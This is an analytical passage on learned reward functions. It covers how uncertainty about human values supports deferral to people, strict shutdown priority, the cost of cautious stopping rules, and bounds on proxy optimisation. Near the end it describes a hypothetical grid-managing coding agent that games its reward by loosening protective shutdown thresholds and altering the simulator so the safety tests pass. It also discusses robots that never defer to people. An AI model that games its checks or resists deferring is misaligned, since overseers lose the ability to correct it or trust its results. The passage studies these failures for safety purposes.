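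A robot that is certain doesn't defer, which is harmless if its certainty is justified but not if it is wrong. Benavoli and colleagues therefore reject reward models that output a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that learned such an estimate from 30 noisy choices never deferred, and only robots that tracked their uncertainty did.

This makes false exactness itself a safety problem. An ordinary reward model scores familiar and unfamiliar responses in the same form, so the system can't determine from the output when to ask for guidance.

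### Leaving some options unranked

The second part of the argument concerns people who are torn between values. Suppose an annotator judges comments on a beginner's poem by honesty and kindness. A frank comment scores 9 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and a gentle one scores 4 and 8. The weight the annotator gives honesty may vary slightly around one half between occasions, so they choose the frank comment about half the time. A robot that assumes a single utility will treat these reversals as errors, although they aren't. By the earlier result, if the robot is also certain about the annotator's utility, it will see no benefit in deferring to someone who appears so unreliable.

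Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that they can't rank two options. The robot then learns a set of utilities, here one for honesty and one for kindness, and treats one option as better only if it is better on both. A comment that scores 10 for honesty and 9 for kindness beats both the frank comment and the gentle one, so the robot can recommend it. The robot leaves the frank and gentle comments unranked. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this restores the case for deferring to people who are rational but torn between values, because the robot no longer treats that conflict as an error.

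They add that an instruction to shut down should have strict priority over every task. A finite bonus for obeying it wouldn't guarantee this, because enough unfinished tasks could outweigh it. They therefore use two utilities ranked with shutdown first, like the lexicographic rewards that put safety first.

The title's "requires" is too strong as a claim about all safe systems, because the proofs assume a machine that maximises a person's expected utility. A system that follows a fixed rule, such as always asking before it spends money, can defer without representing uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees can also fail if the machine and the person have different beliefs about the world. Still, the argument is a good reason not to give a utility maximiser one precise reward function learned from forced choices.

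### The costs of caution

A system that acts only when all its utilities agree will often be undecided. If two options differ at random on each of k unrelated utilities, the chance that one is better on all of them is 2 × (½)ᵏ. This is 50% for two utilities, about 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. The system must then ask someone, do nothing or use another rule to choose. Asking takes people's time. In the refund example, deferring to a perfect owner is worth 4 points more than going ahead, so the robot shouldn't ask if the time it takes is worth 5 points.

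Caution can also give up improvement that would have been safe. Karwowski and colleagues designed a rule that stops training before the true reward can fall. The developer supplies an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its full rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the gain drops below half the full rate. The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. When training stopped, most of the possible true rewards would still have been rising.

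Someone must specify the uncertainty by choosing θ, or the set of possible reward functions and their probabilities, as well as a model of how often people make mistakes. If θ is too small, the stopping rule may do no better than ordinary training in the worst case. A robot that overestimates the owner's error rate will defer to the owner too little.

Averaging over possible reward functions also brings back the problem of units. In the refund example, the robot assigns 60% probability to one view of the owner's utility and 40% to another. If we double the second view's values, which changes only its unit, the plan's average result falls from 2 to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and a robot that can't ask the owner should do nothing instead of going ahead. A system that is uncertain about value therefore still needs a common scale, unless it avoids averaging.

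### Is a good approximation enough?

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that no useful instrument is exact, and that a good approximation is enough if we don't optimise it too hard. Skalse and colleagues themselves remarked in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* supports the reply with a result called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however tight the limit on how much information a proxy can contain about the true reward, some proxy within that limit, optimised by some limited amount, will beat the best policy chosen in complete ignorance.

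Suppose a learned reward function gives every response the policy could produce a score, the proxy reward, that is within ε of its true reward. The proxy reward of the truly best policy is then at most ε below its true reward. Training finds a policy with at least as high a proxy reward, and that policy's true reward is at most ε below its proxy reward. So the trained policy is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard we optimise. If no score is off by more than 0.1 points, for example, the trained policy is at most 0.2 points worse than the best one.

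Benchmarks can't establish this condition because they measure average accuracy on chosen examples, while the bound has to hold for the worst response that training could find. Success with one policy can't establish it either. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when researchers reuse them to train a new policy from scratch.

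If we can't bound the error everywhere, we can try to work out how far the policy can safely move. Aouad and colleagues recommend a divergence limit of about log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the limit would be about 7, and ten times as much data would raise it by only 2.3. The formula is a useful guide to how the limit should grow, but nobody knows p for a real language model, and the theory assumes that the values of different responses are independent and follow a bell curve. The legal model's early decline also suggests that a limit that is safe for one task may not be safe for another.

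The most direct evidence would come from measuring true quality during training with something independent of the proxy, such as correct answers, expert judgements or later outcomes. Developers could stop when this measure levels off, even if the proxy is still rising. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* explains that, under simplifying assumptions, training on a proxy should raise the expert's reward as long as the two are positively correlated on the same prompts. Developers could check this correlation before training, but it depends on which responses the policy produces, so they would need to measure it again as the policy changes.

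A limit that is safe for one system may also be unsafe for a more capable one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* describes a hypothetical coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. A weak agent can do little harm, since people would reject its code changes. A very capable one could prevent outages by loosening the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass.

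The paper proves that, under its assumptions, an agent this capable is safe only if the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about blackouts in another group. If human values have more structure than that, a proxy with much less information might be enough. But tests on the weak agent wouldn't show whether the proxy was good enough for the capable one.
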